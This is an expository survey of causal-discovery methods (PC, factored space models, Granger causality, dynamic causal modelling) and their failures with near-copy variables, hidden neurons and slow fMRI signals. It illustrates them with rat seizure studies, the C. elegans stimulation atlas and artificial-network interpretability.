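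PC treats each of these zeros as proof that a link is absent. *Causal discovery in high-dimensional, multicollinear datasets* explains that the original version deletes each link as soon as a test finds independence, so the result can depend on the order of the tests. With recordings of A, B and C, it deletes the first two links it tests and keeps the third, because no neighbour remains to condition on. If the third is B–C, PC returns only the false link. A later version, PC-stable, deletes links only at the end of each round, so it would delete all three and leave the units unconnected even though they always agree.

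Knowing the layers doesn't help, because A and B are both in a position to drive C. C could also depend on both of them. Four different mechanisms would produce identical recordings, and forcing units off while U is on gives these results:

| How C works | C after forcing A off | C after forcing B off |
|---|---|---|
| Copies A | Off | On |
| Copies B | On | Off |
| On only if A and B are both on | Off | Off |
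| On if either A or B is on | On | On |

In the network described here, changing A changes C, but changing B does not. The mechanisms differ only when A and B are in different states, which never happens in the recordings. In the last row, changing either unit alone has no effect because the other serves as a backup. To see an effect, the experimenter has to force both off, or force one on while U is off. Some larger networks contain circuits that experimenters cannot tell apart by intervening.

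A few copying errors would break the symmetry. If B miscopies U one time in a hundred, I(A;C|B) rises to 0.08 bits, because C matches A whenever A and B differ, while I(B;C|A) stays at zero.

### How many samples near-copies require

Real activations are rarely coin flips, so consider a continuous version. Let S be a signal with a standard normal distribution, and let

A = S + N₁,  B = S + N₂,  C = A + N₃

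where the noise terms are independent. N₁ and N₂ have variance 0.01, and N₃ has variance 1. The correlation between A and C is 0.71, and between B and C it is 0.70. An analyst comparing these would have little reason to prefer A.

The partial correlation of B and C given A is exactly zero. Given B, A has a variance of only about 0.02, and only this remaining variation can show A's separate influence on C. The noise in C has variance 1, so the partial correlation of A and C given B is √(0.02/1.02), or about 0.14.

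Detecting a partial correlation this small with 80 percent probability takes about 400 samples at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 100 samples, the test misses the real link 72 percent of the time. PC would then usually leave C unconnected, despite its correlation of 0.71 with A.

| Variance of the copying noise | Correlation of A and B | Partial correlation of A and C given B | Samples needed |
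|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 400 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.045 | 3,900 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.014 | 39,000 |

If the noise variance is v, the number of samples needed is roughly 4/v, so copies with a tenth of the noise variance require ten times as much data. An experimenter who sets A to random values with its usual spread needs about 13 runs to detect the effect on C, however similar A and B normally are. The same experiment on B finds no effect on C.

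When the copying noise is zero, no sample is large enough to recover the correct links. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes the same failure in a chain from X through Y to Z, where Y is a function of X. PC deletes the link from Y to Z because X already determines Y, and it deletes the link from X to Z because X acts only through Y, which leaves Z with no causes in the inferred graph.

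### Why trained networks are close to the deterministic case

A trained network normally produces the same activations every time it receives the same input, so its units have no noise of their own and all the variation in their activations comes from differences between inputs. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a LessWrong post about identifying circuits, concludes that no faithful causal graph exists over the activations because every neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below.

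Suppose an analyst records every unit in three successive layers. The activations in the first layer determine those in the second and third, so conditioning on the first layer removes any link between the second and third from the data, however strong the connection is. If the input is also a node, conditioning on it removes every link between internal units.

In practice, analysts condition on a few units at a time. Other features of the input then act as noise, and the difficulty depends on how nearly the units copy one another. Analysts have some reason to expect near-copies in a transformer, because a layer that adds little to the residual stream leaves it almost unchanged.

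Sample size is less of an obstacle in artificial networks than in brains, since running a model on 39,000 inputs may take very little compute. But a test sensitive enough to detect a partial correlation of 0.014 will also detect small errors in its assumptions. For instance, if C's response to A is slightly curved, a linear test may leave enough variation unexplained to create a false link from B to C.

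### Proposed repairs

An analyst could group the copies instead of trying to separate them. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) considers groups of nearly indistinguishable variables, such as measurements at neighbouring points on a weather map. Faithfulness can fail inside a group and still hold between groups. In the copying example, an arrow from the pair {A, B} to C would be correct, though it would not show which member of the pair matters. A version of PC by Lemeire and colleagues, described in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), tests whether two variables are equally informative about a third. The analyst can at least learn from this test that A and B are interchangeable as predictors of C.

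Li, Dai and colleagues, in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, replace faithfulness with a weaker assumption, that the true graph and its equivalents have fewer links than any other graph satisfying the Markov assumption. Their algorithm finds clusters of variables that determine one another, ignores the independences that result, and then searches exhaustively for the sparsest graph around each cluster. This can recover links that PC deletes, but it can't resolve the exact copying example, because the graph with links A–B and A–C fits as well as the graph with links A–B and B–C, and both have two links.

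Factored space models go further and replace the graph. Scott Garrabrant, who developed the idea, explained in AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) that a coarse description of something is a deterministic function of a finer one, and that inferring causes from data works much worse when variables are related in this way. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows the problem with a list of numbers X, their average Y, and a noisy copy Z of that average. Z is independent of X given Y, and independent of Y given X. Any graph with both of these separations would also have to separate Z from X and Y together, but Z depends on them. So no graph can match all the independences in the data.

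A factored space model starts from independent sources of randomness, called factors, and treats every variable as a function of them. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. Conditioning can enlarge a history. For example, given that two coins landed the same way, the history of the first coin's result includes both coins. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent given that third variable under every choice of probabilities for the factors. The theorem holds even when some variables are deterministic functions of others, a case where d-separation fails.

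In the exact copying example, the only factor is U. Given A, no uncertainty about C remains, so C's conditional history is empty and C is structurally independent of B. Likewise, C is structurally independent of A given B. The model represents both zeros correctly, but it does not identify the driver, because A, B and C all have the same unconditional history.

It does better if each copy makes its own occasional errors. A's history then consists of U and A's errors, and C's history contains both plus C's own errors. Garrabrant and colleagues say that one variable comes before another if the first variable's history is part of the second's. A therefore comes before C, but B does not, because B's errors never reach C.

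Applying the theory to a neural network would take further work. The theorem applies to variables with finitely many values, and it tests independence in a given model rather than finding the factors in recordings. Garrabrant and colleagues mention neural network interpretability as an application that interests them but do not develop it.

Soares and colleagues replace exact independence with a "naturalness" assumption that the strength of an observed association limits the strength of the causal dependence behind it. They estimate that limit from experiments on similar problems, then use it to calculate a range of possible effects where only observational data exist. For a neural network, this would mean intervening on some components to learn how far to trust observational edges between others. So far they have developed the method for a single cause and effect, and it requires comparable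 experiments.

### Adapting PC to recordings of neurons

Neurons are noisy, so exact copying is less of a concern in brains. But neurons form feedback loops, which PC's graphs do not allow, and successive recordings of the same neuron are not independent samples. *Statistical perspective on functional and causal neural connectomics* (Biswas and Shlizerman, 2022) introduces Time-Aware PC to handle both problems. It treats each neuron at each moment as a separate node, so a loop between two neurons becomes a path that runs forward in time. It also takes its samples from well-separated stretches of the recording.

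The algorithm runs PC repeatedly on random parts of the data and reverses any arrow that points backwards in time. It then merges the nodes that belong to each neuron, keeps the arrows that recur often enough, and drops those less than a tenth as strong as the strongest. The reversal step uses time in the same way as layer order, to correct the direction of a link that PC has already found.

Biswas and Shlizerman tested the method on networks of four neurons, simulating each network 25 times. The table gives the percentage of real links found, followed by the percentage of absent links wrongly included.

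| Simulated network | Granger causality | Ordinary PC | Time-Aware PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 33 / 0 | 71 / 11.5 | 100 / 0 |
| Nonlinear | 33 / 0 | 64 / 2.4 | 100 / 0 |
| Recurrent | 14 / 0 | 29 / 3.7 | 81 / 0 |

Granger causality does badly on the linear network, even though a linear method should do best there. None of the methods detected the link from neuron 3 to neuron 4 in the recurrent network, probably because neuron 4's influence on itself was much stronger. These simulations are also easy in one respect, because the algorithm has data from every neuron.

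On a benchmark of real river flows, Time-Aware PC found 100 percent of the true links but also reported 28 percent of the links that were absent. Its score, the first percentage minus the second, was 72, compared with 60 for ordinary PC and 37 for Granger causality. On a synthetic benchmark it scored 84, slightly behind two other time-series methods at 86 and 87, while ordinary PC scored 19.

Biswas and Shlizerman also applied the algorithm to recordings from mice watching images. Its link strengths had a correlation of about 0.9 with those in a partial-correlation map of the same neurons, whereas the Granger map had a correlation near zero. They count this in the algorithm's favour because a causal map should resemble a subset of the associations. But both maps come from the same recordings, and the researchers had no map made by intervention to compare them with.

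Time order is also less useful when measurements are slow. *Causal functional connectivity in Alzheimer's disease computed from time series fMRI data* applies Time-Aware PC to brain scans taken every three seconds. Many neural interactions are much faster than that, so a cause and its effect can fall within the same scan.

### Neurons that nobody recorded

Time-Aware PC assumes that every common cause has been recorded, yet most experiments record only a small fraction of the neurons in a circuit. An extension of PC called FCI can sometimes detect a hidden common cause. Suppose a hidden unit drives both A and B, a recorded unit P drives A, and a recorded unit Q drives B. P is independent of B, so A must be a collider, which means the link between A and B has an arrowhead at A. By the same reasoning with Q, the link also has an arrowhead at B. With arrowheads at both ends, neither unit can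 cause the other, so they must have a hidden common cause.

FCI needs suitable units such as P and Q, and it leaves many links undetermined. *Causal Discovery in High-Dimensional Point Process Networks with Hidden Nodes* (Wang and Shojaie, 2021) cites an earlier test on time series in which FCI found few of the true causal links. The paper's own method, hp-trim, models how each neuron's spikes briefly raise or lower the firing rates of others. A hidden neuron that drives many recorded ones tends to produce strong patterns of shared activity. Hp-trim shrinks the strongest patterns in the data before estimating individual links, which reduces the bias from hidden neurons.

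Wang and Shojaie simulated 200 neurons and hid half of them. With the longer of two recording lengths, hp-trim found almost all of the 200 true links between recorded neurons, along with about 50 false ones. An analysis that ignored the hidden neurons found only half of the true links with the same number of false ones, and when it found all the true links, it also included about 400 false ones. A competing method, HIVE, never found more than half of the true links. In another network that met HIVE's assumptions, HIVE was almost perfect when given the correct number of hidden factors. When it had to estimate the number, it found about 40 of 100 true links with 100 false ones, while hp-trim found all 100 with 50 false ones.

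Wang and Shojaie then analysed 25 neurons from a mouse's olfactory bulb. They removed 5, 10 and 15 neurons from the data and ran hp-trim again. Every link it found among the remaining neurons had also appeared in the full analysis, which they take as a sign that the method's assumptions probably hold. The results were stable when recorded neurons were removed, but neurons absent from both analyses could still have had a strong influence. Wang and Shojaie therefore describe hp-trim as primarily a way to generate causal hypotheses.

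## Finding where seizures start in rats: brain scans checked against electrodes

Checking hypotheses of this kind requires independent evidence about the same connections. David, Guillemain and colleagues (2008) obtained such evidence from epileptic rats in *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*. They used brain scans to infer the direction of influence between three regions, then compared the result with recordings from electrodes inside the same regions in other rats of the same strain. Granger causality identified the wrong region as the source of the seizures when they applied it directly to the scans, but identified the right one after they corrected for differences in blood flow.

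### Rats with absence seizures

Absence seizures interrupt behaviour without causing convulsions. David and colleagues used a strain of rats bred for such seizures over 80 generations. At rest, these rats have a seizure about once a minute, lasting 20 seconds on average. During a seizure, the animal freezes and its brain produces a regular pattern of electrical spikes and slow waves.

Neuroscientists had long disagreed about whether the seizures begin in the cortex or in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. In this strain, earlier electrode recordings pointed to a part of the cortex that processes touch on the face. In an intervention that supported this, experimenters stopped the seizures by silencing the face area with tetrodotoxin, which blocks nerve impulses. David and colleagues cited that result as unpublished data. They expected a correct analysis to show the face area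 driving the other two regions they studied, the thalamus and the striatum (a deeper structure that helps control seizures).

The researchers scanned six rats using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the changes in blood supply that follow nerve impulses, not the impulses themselves. The scans measured blood volume throughout the brain every three seconds, while electrodes on the skull recorded when seizures occurred. In five other rats, electrodes inside the three regions sampled electrical activity 2,000 times a second. The researchers analysed 72 seizures from these five animals.

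### Two answers from the same scans

For each pair of regions, David and colleagues computed Granger causality (how much the past of one region's signal improves prediction of the other's) in both directions and subtracted one value from the other. They did this on the raw scans, then again after deconvolution, which estimates the neural activity that produced the recorded blood signal, given how quickly blood responds in each region.

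| Pair of regions | Granger causality, raw scans | Granger causality, corrected scans | Electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face area and striatum | Striatum drives (p < 0.001) | Face area drives (p = 0.038) | Face area drives (p < 10⁻⁹) |
| Face area and thalamus | No clear direction | Face area drives (p = 0.002) | Face area drives (p < 0.002) |
| Striatum and thalamus | Striatum drives (p = 0.023) | Striatum drives (p = 0.046) | No clear direction |

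The electrode column comes from generalised synchronisation, which tests whether one region's state is a function of another's. The timing of individual spikes also indicated that the face area was the driver. On average, spikes peaked there 5.5 milliseconds earlier than in the thalamus and 10 milliseconds earlier than in the striatum, although in one of the five rats the thalamus led the face area by 2.2 milliseconds.

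The correction therefore recovered the driver, but the corrected map also includes a link from striatum to thalamus that does not appear in the electrode data. Two of the map's three links only just pass the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Results varied between rats, and the pattern was clear only for the group.

Like the scans, the electrodes only observed the brain, so the timing of the spikes cannot rule out a fourth region whose activity reaches the face area first. The toxin experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the brain. The raw map was wrong about where seizures start, but the striatum does affect them. David and colleagues cite experiments in which stimulating dopamine transmission there suppressed seizures and blocking it made them worse.

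### How slow blood flow reverses cause and effect

Suppose a seizure begins in region A and reaches region B after 1.5 seconds. After the neurons become active, blood volume takes 8 seconds to peak in A but only 4 seconds in B.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons become active | 0 s | 1.5 s |
| Delay of the blood response | 8 s | 4 s |
| Blood volume peaks | 8 s | 5.5 s |

The scanner records B's peak 2.5 seconds before A's. B's past therefore helps to predict A, and Granger causality analysis wrongly indicates that B drives A. This reversal can happen whenever the blood response is slower in the driving region than in the driven region by more than the time the neural signal takes to travel between them.

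This problem was extreme in the rats. David and colleagues estimated that the blood response in the face area was 21 seconds wide at half its height, compared with 7 seconds in the thalamus and 8.5 in the striatum. The face area had the earliest neural activity but by far the slowest blood response, apparently because the normal feedback that limits blood flow had almost disappeared there.

An analyst who knows both delays can subtract them and recover the true order. In the example, the recovered order is correct as long as the estimated difference between the delays is off by less than 1.5 seconds. The margin was similar in the rats, because their seizures took about 1.5 seconds to spread from the face area to the other regions. Ordinary signals between brain regions take milliseconds, so the correction must be far more accurate for them.

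Differences in blood flow also affect scans of people. In *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging*, Bielczyk, Uithol and colleagues (2019) report that the apparent hubs of influence in one study, *BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy*, were mainly large arteries and veins. They also cite a more favourable study, in which Granger causality from fMRI agreed with magnetic recordings of the brain's electrical activity.

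*Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?* defends the method with simulations of two regions that influence each other. When the neural influence in one direction increased, Granger causality for that direction tended to increase in the simulated scans. A test at the 1 percent level detected this relationship half the time, with a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. This supports comparing one connection across two conditions, since the blood delays may be much the same in both. It gives weaker support for comparing the two directions of a connection, as David and colleagues did with the raw scans.

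### Dynamic causal modelling

David and colleagues also analysed the scans with dynamic causal modelling (DCM), which builds the blood response into the model instead of correcting for it beforehand. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the regions and list the candidate graphs. Each candidate specifies which regions influence which others, and where outside input enters.
2. Write an equation for the hidden neural activity. In the standard version it is dz/dt = (A + Σ uⱼBⱼ)z + Cu. Here z is the activity of all the regions, u is the outside input, A contains the strengths of the connections, Bⱼ describes how input j changes those strengths, and C describes where the input enters.
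3. Add a measurement model that converts neural activity into a scanner signal. Activity widens the blood vessels, blood flow rises, and blood volume follows. Each region has its own parameters, so one may respond more slowly than another.
4. Fit each candidate by adjusting the neural and blood-flow parameters together until the predicted signal resembles the recorded one.
5. Compare the candidates by their evidence, which is the probability of the data under each model. Evidence rewards a good fit but penalises unnecessary complexity. If the logarithms of two models' evidence differ by 3, the data are about 20 times more probable under the better one.

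Unlike Granger causality, DCM starts from an explicit hypothesis about which neural influences produced the data. But nobody intervenes on the brain, so the directed connections in DCM are still inferred from recordings.

David and colleagues compared 15 candidate models, five for each possible driver. Across the group, the five models with the face area as driver had the most evidence. In two of the six rats, the best single model had the striatum as driver, though in one of them the margin was negligible. When the researchers pooled the five models for each driver, the face area had the most evidence in every rat. DCM also estimated a slow blood response in the face area and a neural lead of about 1.5 seconds, close to the delay measured with electrodes in earlier work.

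DCM did not have to infer the timing of the seizures from the scans. The skull electrodes recorded when each seizure occurred, and every candidate network fed that signal into its presumed driver. The result also depended on which candidates were compared. Three regions can have six arrows between them, which allows 64 graphs before choosing where the input enters. All 15 candidates were one-way networks, so none included the loop between cortex and thalamus that takes part in these seizures, and none included a fourth region. If the true driver had been outside these three regions, DCM would still have returned the best of the 15.

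Bielczyk and colleagues say that the key to a DCM analysis is defining the candidate graphs, and they recommend doing so from existing research before seeing the results. Testing every possible graph soon becomes impossible, because ten regions allow 90 arrows and about 10²⁷ graphs. *Network discovery with DCM* reports an automated search that found the correct graph in all 200 of its simulations. That search assumes that every link runs in both directions, as Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series*. It therefore tests which regions are linked, but not the direction of influence.

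### Links and directions in simulated brains

Simulation allows a broader test, because the researcher knows the true network. In *Network modelling methods for FMRI*, Smith and colleagues (2011) generated artificial scans under 28 conditions, with 50 simulated people in each and networks of 5 to 50 regions. They tested 38 methods of recovering the connections.

Several methods were good at detecting links, among them partial correlation, which removes what the other regions explain. Finding the direction of a link was much harder, and methods based on time lags, including Granger causality, performed very poorly. The most damaging error was drawing region boundaries in the wrong places, which mixes signals from different sources.

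The design of the simulation explains much of this. Neural signals took about 50 milliseconds to pass between regions, which is long for a brain and should have favoured the lag-based methods. But the delay before the blood response varied between regions with a standard deviation of half a second, and the simulated scanner took an image only every three seconds. If these delays are independent and normally distributed, the driving region's blood response comes first in only 53 percent of pairs. A neural lag of 1.5 seconds, as in the rats, would raise this to 98 percent. Detecting a link is easier than finding its direction because the simulated inputs stayed in each state for several seconds, so two linked regions remain well correlated after a shift of half a second.

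*Initial validation for the estimation of resting-state fMRI effective connectivity* (2016) compares Granger causality with Patel's tau on four of these simulations, using its own measure of accuracy. Patel's tau infers direction from how often each region is active without the other, and Smith and colleagues had found it reasonably successful at this.

| Regions in the network | Granger causality | Patel's tau |
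|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Newer methods do much better. Ramsey, Hanson and Glymour replied to Smith and colleagues within the year with *Multi-subject search correctly identifies causal connections and most causal directions* (2011), which analysed several simulated people together. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues later found several methods whose arrows were correct more than 80 percent of the time, on average, in their own simulations. Their two new methods use how the signal's distribution differs from a bell curve instead of its timing. These tests pooled ten scanning sessions and sampled every 1.2 seconds, so the methods had far more data than one of Smith's simulated people provided.

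*Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) tested a neural-network method on 27 of the original 28 simulations. Its average score was 0.96. The score is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen absent one, and guessing gives 0.5. So direction can be recovered from Smith's artificial scans after all. But real brains may violate the simulator's assumptions, and researchers can rarely check the resulting maps by intervening on people.

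Pairwise correlations are a poor guide to a network's wiring, even when they are statistically reliable. Schmittmann, Jahfari and colleagues (2015) simulated networks of 2,000 nodes in *Making Large-Scale Networks from fMRI Data* and found that these correlations could misrepresent a network's overall shape. A network could look "small-world", with mostly local links but short routes between any two nodes, when it was not. Indirect connections also produce correlations, so quite different wirings can give similar maps.

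### Hidden inputs and equally good explanations

Electrodes avoid the delay in blood flow, but they record only a tiny fraction of a brain's neurons. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* (Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues, 2026) examines how the unrecorded neurons affect a common type of model. These models predict a neuron's activity from the influence of a stimulus, called tuning, and the influence of the other recorded neurons, called coupling. Earlier studies with such models concluded that coupling matters far more than tuning.

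A small example shows how hidden activity can inflate coupling. Two recorded neurons, V and W, both respond to a stimulus x and to an unrecorded neuron z, and there is no connection between them:

W = x + z + n₁

V = x + z + n₂

Let x, z and the two noise terms be independent, each with variance 1. Regressing V on W and x then gives V = 0.5W + 0.5x plus an error. The estimated coupling is 0.5 when it should be 0, and the estimated effect of the stimulus is 0.5 when it should be 1. Because W carries information about z, the regression attributes z's influence to W.

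Adding a hidden variable to the model is not enough to fix this. The true description, with no coupling and private noise of variance 1 in V, fits the recordings perfectly, but so does a false one in which W drives V with strength 0.5, z does not affect V, and V's private noise has variance 1.5. Infinitely many descriptions in between fit equally well, so statisticians call the model non-identifiable.

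When Sachdeva and colleagues fitted such a model from 30 random starting points, they got nearly the same wrong answer every time, with too much coupling and too little tuning. The solutions clustered around the description that gives the target neuron the most private noise, which in the example above is the false one. Getting a stable result from repeated analyses therefore doesn't protect against this error.

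Their remedy is to assume that many of the possible influences are exactly zero, identify those first, and then estimate the rest. If the analyst knows that W does not drive V, the remaining estimates in the example become correct. In the simulations without time, the errors almost vanished when the researchers supplied the true list of nonzero influences, and were somewhat larger when an algorithm had to infer the list from data.

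Predicting the present from the past does not remove the problem either. Sachdeva and colleagues show that coupling estimates in a model that includes time are accurate if the hidden activity is unrelated from one moment to the next, but not if it persists. Persistent hidden activity affects both a neuron's past and its neighbour's present, so it also confounds Granger causality.

The size of the error varied across real recordings. In a monkey's visual cortex, accounting for hidden activity in the model with time substantially reduced the estimated coupling and barely changed the tuning. In a rat's hippocampus, neither changed much. In another set of recordings from visual cortex and one from a rat's auditory cortex, accounting for hidden activity in the model without time increased the tuning, as expected, but also increased the individual coupling strengths, which the simulations had not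 predicted. Coupling was still the largest influence in the cortical recordings. The true connections are unknown in all of these data sets, so the comparisons show how much the estimates depend on the model, but only the simulations can show which estimates are right.

### Prediction and the choice of experiments

Defenders of functional connectivity can accept all of this and still find it useful. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI*, by Pervaiz, Vidaurre and colleagues, uses the statistical links between brain regions to predict behavioural traits. A correlation that comes from a hidden common cause can predict traits well if it also holds in the people whose traits are being predicted.

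Correlation also has practical advantages for exploration. Silverstein, Bressler and Diwadkar (2016), in *Inferring the Dysconnection Syndrome in Schizophrenia*, note that it requires weaker assumptions than methods that infer direction, works with shorter recordings, and is less sensitive to processing that disturbs the fine timing of the signal. A researcher can use correlation to scan many regions and choose a few for closer study.

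Bielczyk and colleagues hold that only an intervention, such as magnetic stimulation of the region or a study of damage to it, can confirm the causal claim. In the rats, the corrected observational map picks out the face area, which is where the toxin stopped the seizures. With the raw map, the experimenters would have gone to the striatum first. A similar error could mislead a surgeon treating a person with epilepsy that drugs cannot control.

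### The same faults in an artificial network

Several of these problems disappear in an artificial network. Researchers can read every activation exactly, with no delay from a blood response and no three-second gap between measurements. They usually know the order in which the layers compute, so they do not have to infer direction from timing. They can also record every component, so unrecorded neurons are a problem only if they record just some of the components. If they group neurons into larger nodes, a bad grouping can still mix unrelated signals.

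Common inputs remain, because many components read the same earlier activations. In the example of V and W, recording z would let the regression find the correct coupling, which is zero. But this works only because W has noise of its own. A trained network normally has no such noise, so W and V would be exact copies, and an experimenter would have to change W to find out whether it drives V.

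## Stimulating neurons in a worm and in simulation

To find out whether one neuron drives another in a living brain, an experimenter has to change the first neuron's activity and watch the second. Randi, Sharma and colleagues did this for most pairs of neurons in the head of the roundworm *C. elegans* (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). Anatomists had already traced the worm's wiring, so researchers can compare the resulting causal map, the physical connections, and the correlations observed without intervention.

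### One neuron at a time

Randi and colleagues bred worms whose neurons responded to light and glowed more brightly when active. Coloured markers let them recognise the same neuron in different animals. They held each worm still but awake under a microscope. Every 30 seconds, a laser activated one neuron, chosen mostly at random, for up to half a second while the microscope recorded the others. They did this in 113 worms, for up to 40 minutes each.

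The method depends on the laser reaching only its target. When the researchers aimed 4 micrometres too high or too low, the neuron did not respond. When they stimulated a target, most of its close neighbours did not respond.

The experiments covered 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of those possible in the head. For each pair, the researchers compared the second neuron's activity after stimulation of the first with its activity in recordings without stimulation. Of these pairs, 1,310 (6 percent) passed the test. Its threshold allows a false-discovery rate of 5 percent, so about 65 of these edges could be false. The researchers used a separate test to identify pairs with good evidence that a response was absent or negligible. Many pairs passed neither test, so a missing edge often means only that the data were inconclusive.

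Eleven percent of the 1,310 edges were inhibitory. This is probably an underestimate, because a neuron that is already silent cannot show a drop in activity. The modified worms crawled at a fifth of the normal speed or less when free to move, so their neurons may not signal exactly like those of ordinary worms.

### Total effects under the name of functional connections

A response shows that a signal travelled from one neuron to the other, but not which route it took. The shortest path through the wiring between the neurons of a connected pair averaged 2.1 steps. The atlas therefore records the total effect of one neuron on another, across all routes.

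Randi and colleagues nevertheless call these pairs "functionally connected", a term most neuroscientists use for correlations. They explain that they mean effective connections, and the edges are causal because they come from intervention. In the study's preprint, *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) admit that the shared name is confusing.

In a linear network, the relation between direct and total effects is simple. If the matrix W contains the strength of every direct connection, the total effects are

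T = W + W² + W³ + …

where W² covers all two-step routes, W³ all three-step routes, and so on. Suppose neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with strength 0.5, and neuron 2 excites neuron 3 with the same strength. The total effect of 1 on 3 is 0.25, so the atlas could contain an edge between two neurons that share no synapse. If neuron 1 also inhibits neuron 3 directly, with strength −0.25, the two routes cancel and the atlas would omit a working connection.

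An analyst could in principle reverse the calculation with W = I − (I + T)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. But this requires every entry of T, and a third of them were never measured. Errors in one entry can also spread to others. Randi and colleagues think that recovering direct connections might need a clearer signal than they had. Their map still avoids the false edges that confounders create in maps built from correlations.

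### Why the wiring diagram predicted the responses poorly

A list of synapses shows only direct connections, so comparing the atlas with it would be unfair. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They based each connection's strength on its number of synapses, estimated from gene expression whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and made standard assumptions about its speed. They then stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time.

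Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to have larger measured responses. Across all pairs, though, the agreement was poor. The researchers measured it with

R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)²

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than assigning every pair the average response. The wiring model scored below 0, so its squared errors were larger than those of that constant guess.

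Some of the error comes from guessing the strengths and signs of connections. Many neurons send both excitatory and inhibitory signals to the same partner, and which will dominate cannot be determined from anatomy. When the researchers fitted the strengths and signs to the measured responses, without adding connections, the agreement improved but remained poor.

The wiring diagram also omits signalling molecules that neurons can release into the surrounding fluid, where they diffuse and act on cells the neurons do not touch. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly. Their shortest wired paths from RID had two or three steps and relied on single contacts that anatomists had found in only one of four worms.

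To test this explanation, Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in 18 mutant worms that cannot release these molecules in the usual way. The three responses to RID shrank or vanished. Across the atlas, 53 pairs of neurons showed a response in ordinary worms and good evidence of no response in the mutants. They consider 53 a lower bound, because many other pairs may use both synapses and diffusing molecules. But the mutation affects every neuron at once, so a lost response shows only that some step between the two neurons needs this kind of release, and other steps may still run through synapses.

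Predicting responses from the wiring diagram alone also produces errors in the opposite direction, since a large fraction of the neuron pairs joined by a synapse showed no meaningful response.

### Three maps of the same animal

In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) asked whether the two maps at least agree in overall shape. They drew both maps for the same 188 head neurons and used an algorithm to sort the neurons into communities with similar patterns of connection.

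| | Wiring diagram | Signal atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Directed edges | 3,250 | 1,151 |
| Share of possible edges | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Communities | 20 | 6 |
| Clustering (how often a neuron's partners are linked to each other) | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The communities in the two maps mostly contain different neurons. Their agreement is 0.105 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings. The clear exception is the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons form their own community in both maps. Only two synaptic connections link these neurons to the rest of the nervous system.

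Neurons that are well connected in one map are often not well connected in the other. A neuron's numbers of edges in the two maps correlate at 0.22, and the only hubs (highly connected neurons) that the maps share are the pair AVEL and AVER, which help drive backward movement. Dvali and colleagues found similar differences after adjusting the maps to have the same number of edges. Uneven sampling is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the number of edges a neuron has in the atlas correlates at 0.71 with how often the researchers observed it. However, they calculate that uneven sampling cannot by itself account for the hubs.

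The third map comes from spontaneous activity. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025), researchers in 2021 compared such recordings with the wiring and found no correlation, and an independent team replicated the result a year later. Randi and colleagues likewise found that synapse counts poorly predicted which neurons were active together. Their simulation of the wiring predicted this somewhat better, and the atlas predicted it best. To derive predictions from the atlas, they activated neurons in a simulation, applied the measured responses, and correlated the results.

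The atlas did much better when only six neurons drove the simulated activity. The researchers picked the six that gave the best match, which favours the atlas, but a similar search did not improve the wiring model. The atlas also did better than the wiring model when every neuron drove the activity.

Randi and colleagues tested how well the atlas predicts correlations, but not how well correlations would recover the atlas, so this success does not mean that correlations could replace it. Confounders produce correlations in the simulation too, so a map of causal edges can correctly predict correlations between neurons that have no effect on each other.

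### What later models recover from the wiring

*Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, a later paper from the same laboratory, suggests that the wiring is much more useful for predicting responses. It describes a linear model that allows one neuron to influence another directly only where the worm has a synapse, and learns the strengths of these influences from the stimulation experiments. For worms left out of the fitting, the model's predictions matched the measured responses 92 percent as well as repeated measurements matched each other. The model accounts for responses between neurons that aren't directly connected by passing signals through several others.

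The 92 percent is a fraction of the correlation between responses in two groups of worms, which is limited by noise. If that correlation were 0.5, a model with a correlation of 0.46 would score 92 percent. But the wiring clearly contributed. Models with the same number of connections in shuffled positions did much worse, and adding connections that the worm does not have did not improve the results.

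Much of the difference between this result and the R² below zero may come from how the models treat time. Randi and colleagues also fitted strengths, but they treated the network as if it had settled into a steady state, while the newer model learns how activity changes over time. The two results also use different measures.

The role of diffusing molecules is less clear. Andrew Leifer, who led both studies, told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires". But any neuron in the worm can reach any other in at most four steps, so a model with adjustable connection strengths may be able to reproduce the effect of a diffusing signal through an indirect wired path. For a particular pair of neurons, the mutant worms provide better evidence than the model's fit, because the experimenters removed the mechanism itself in those worms.

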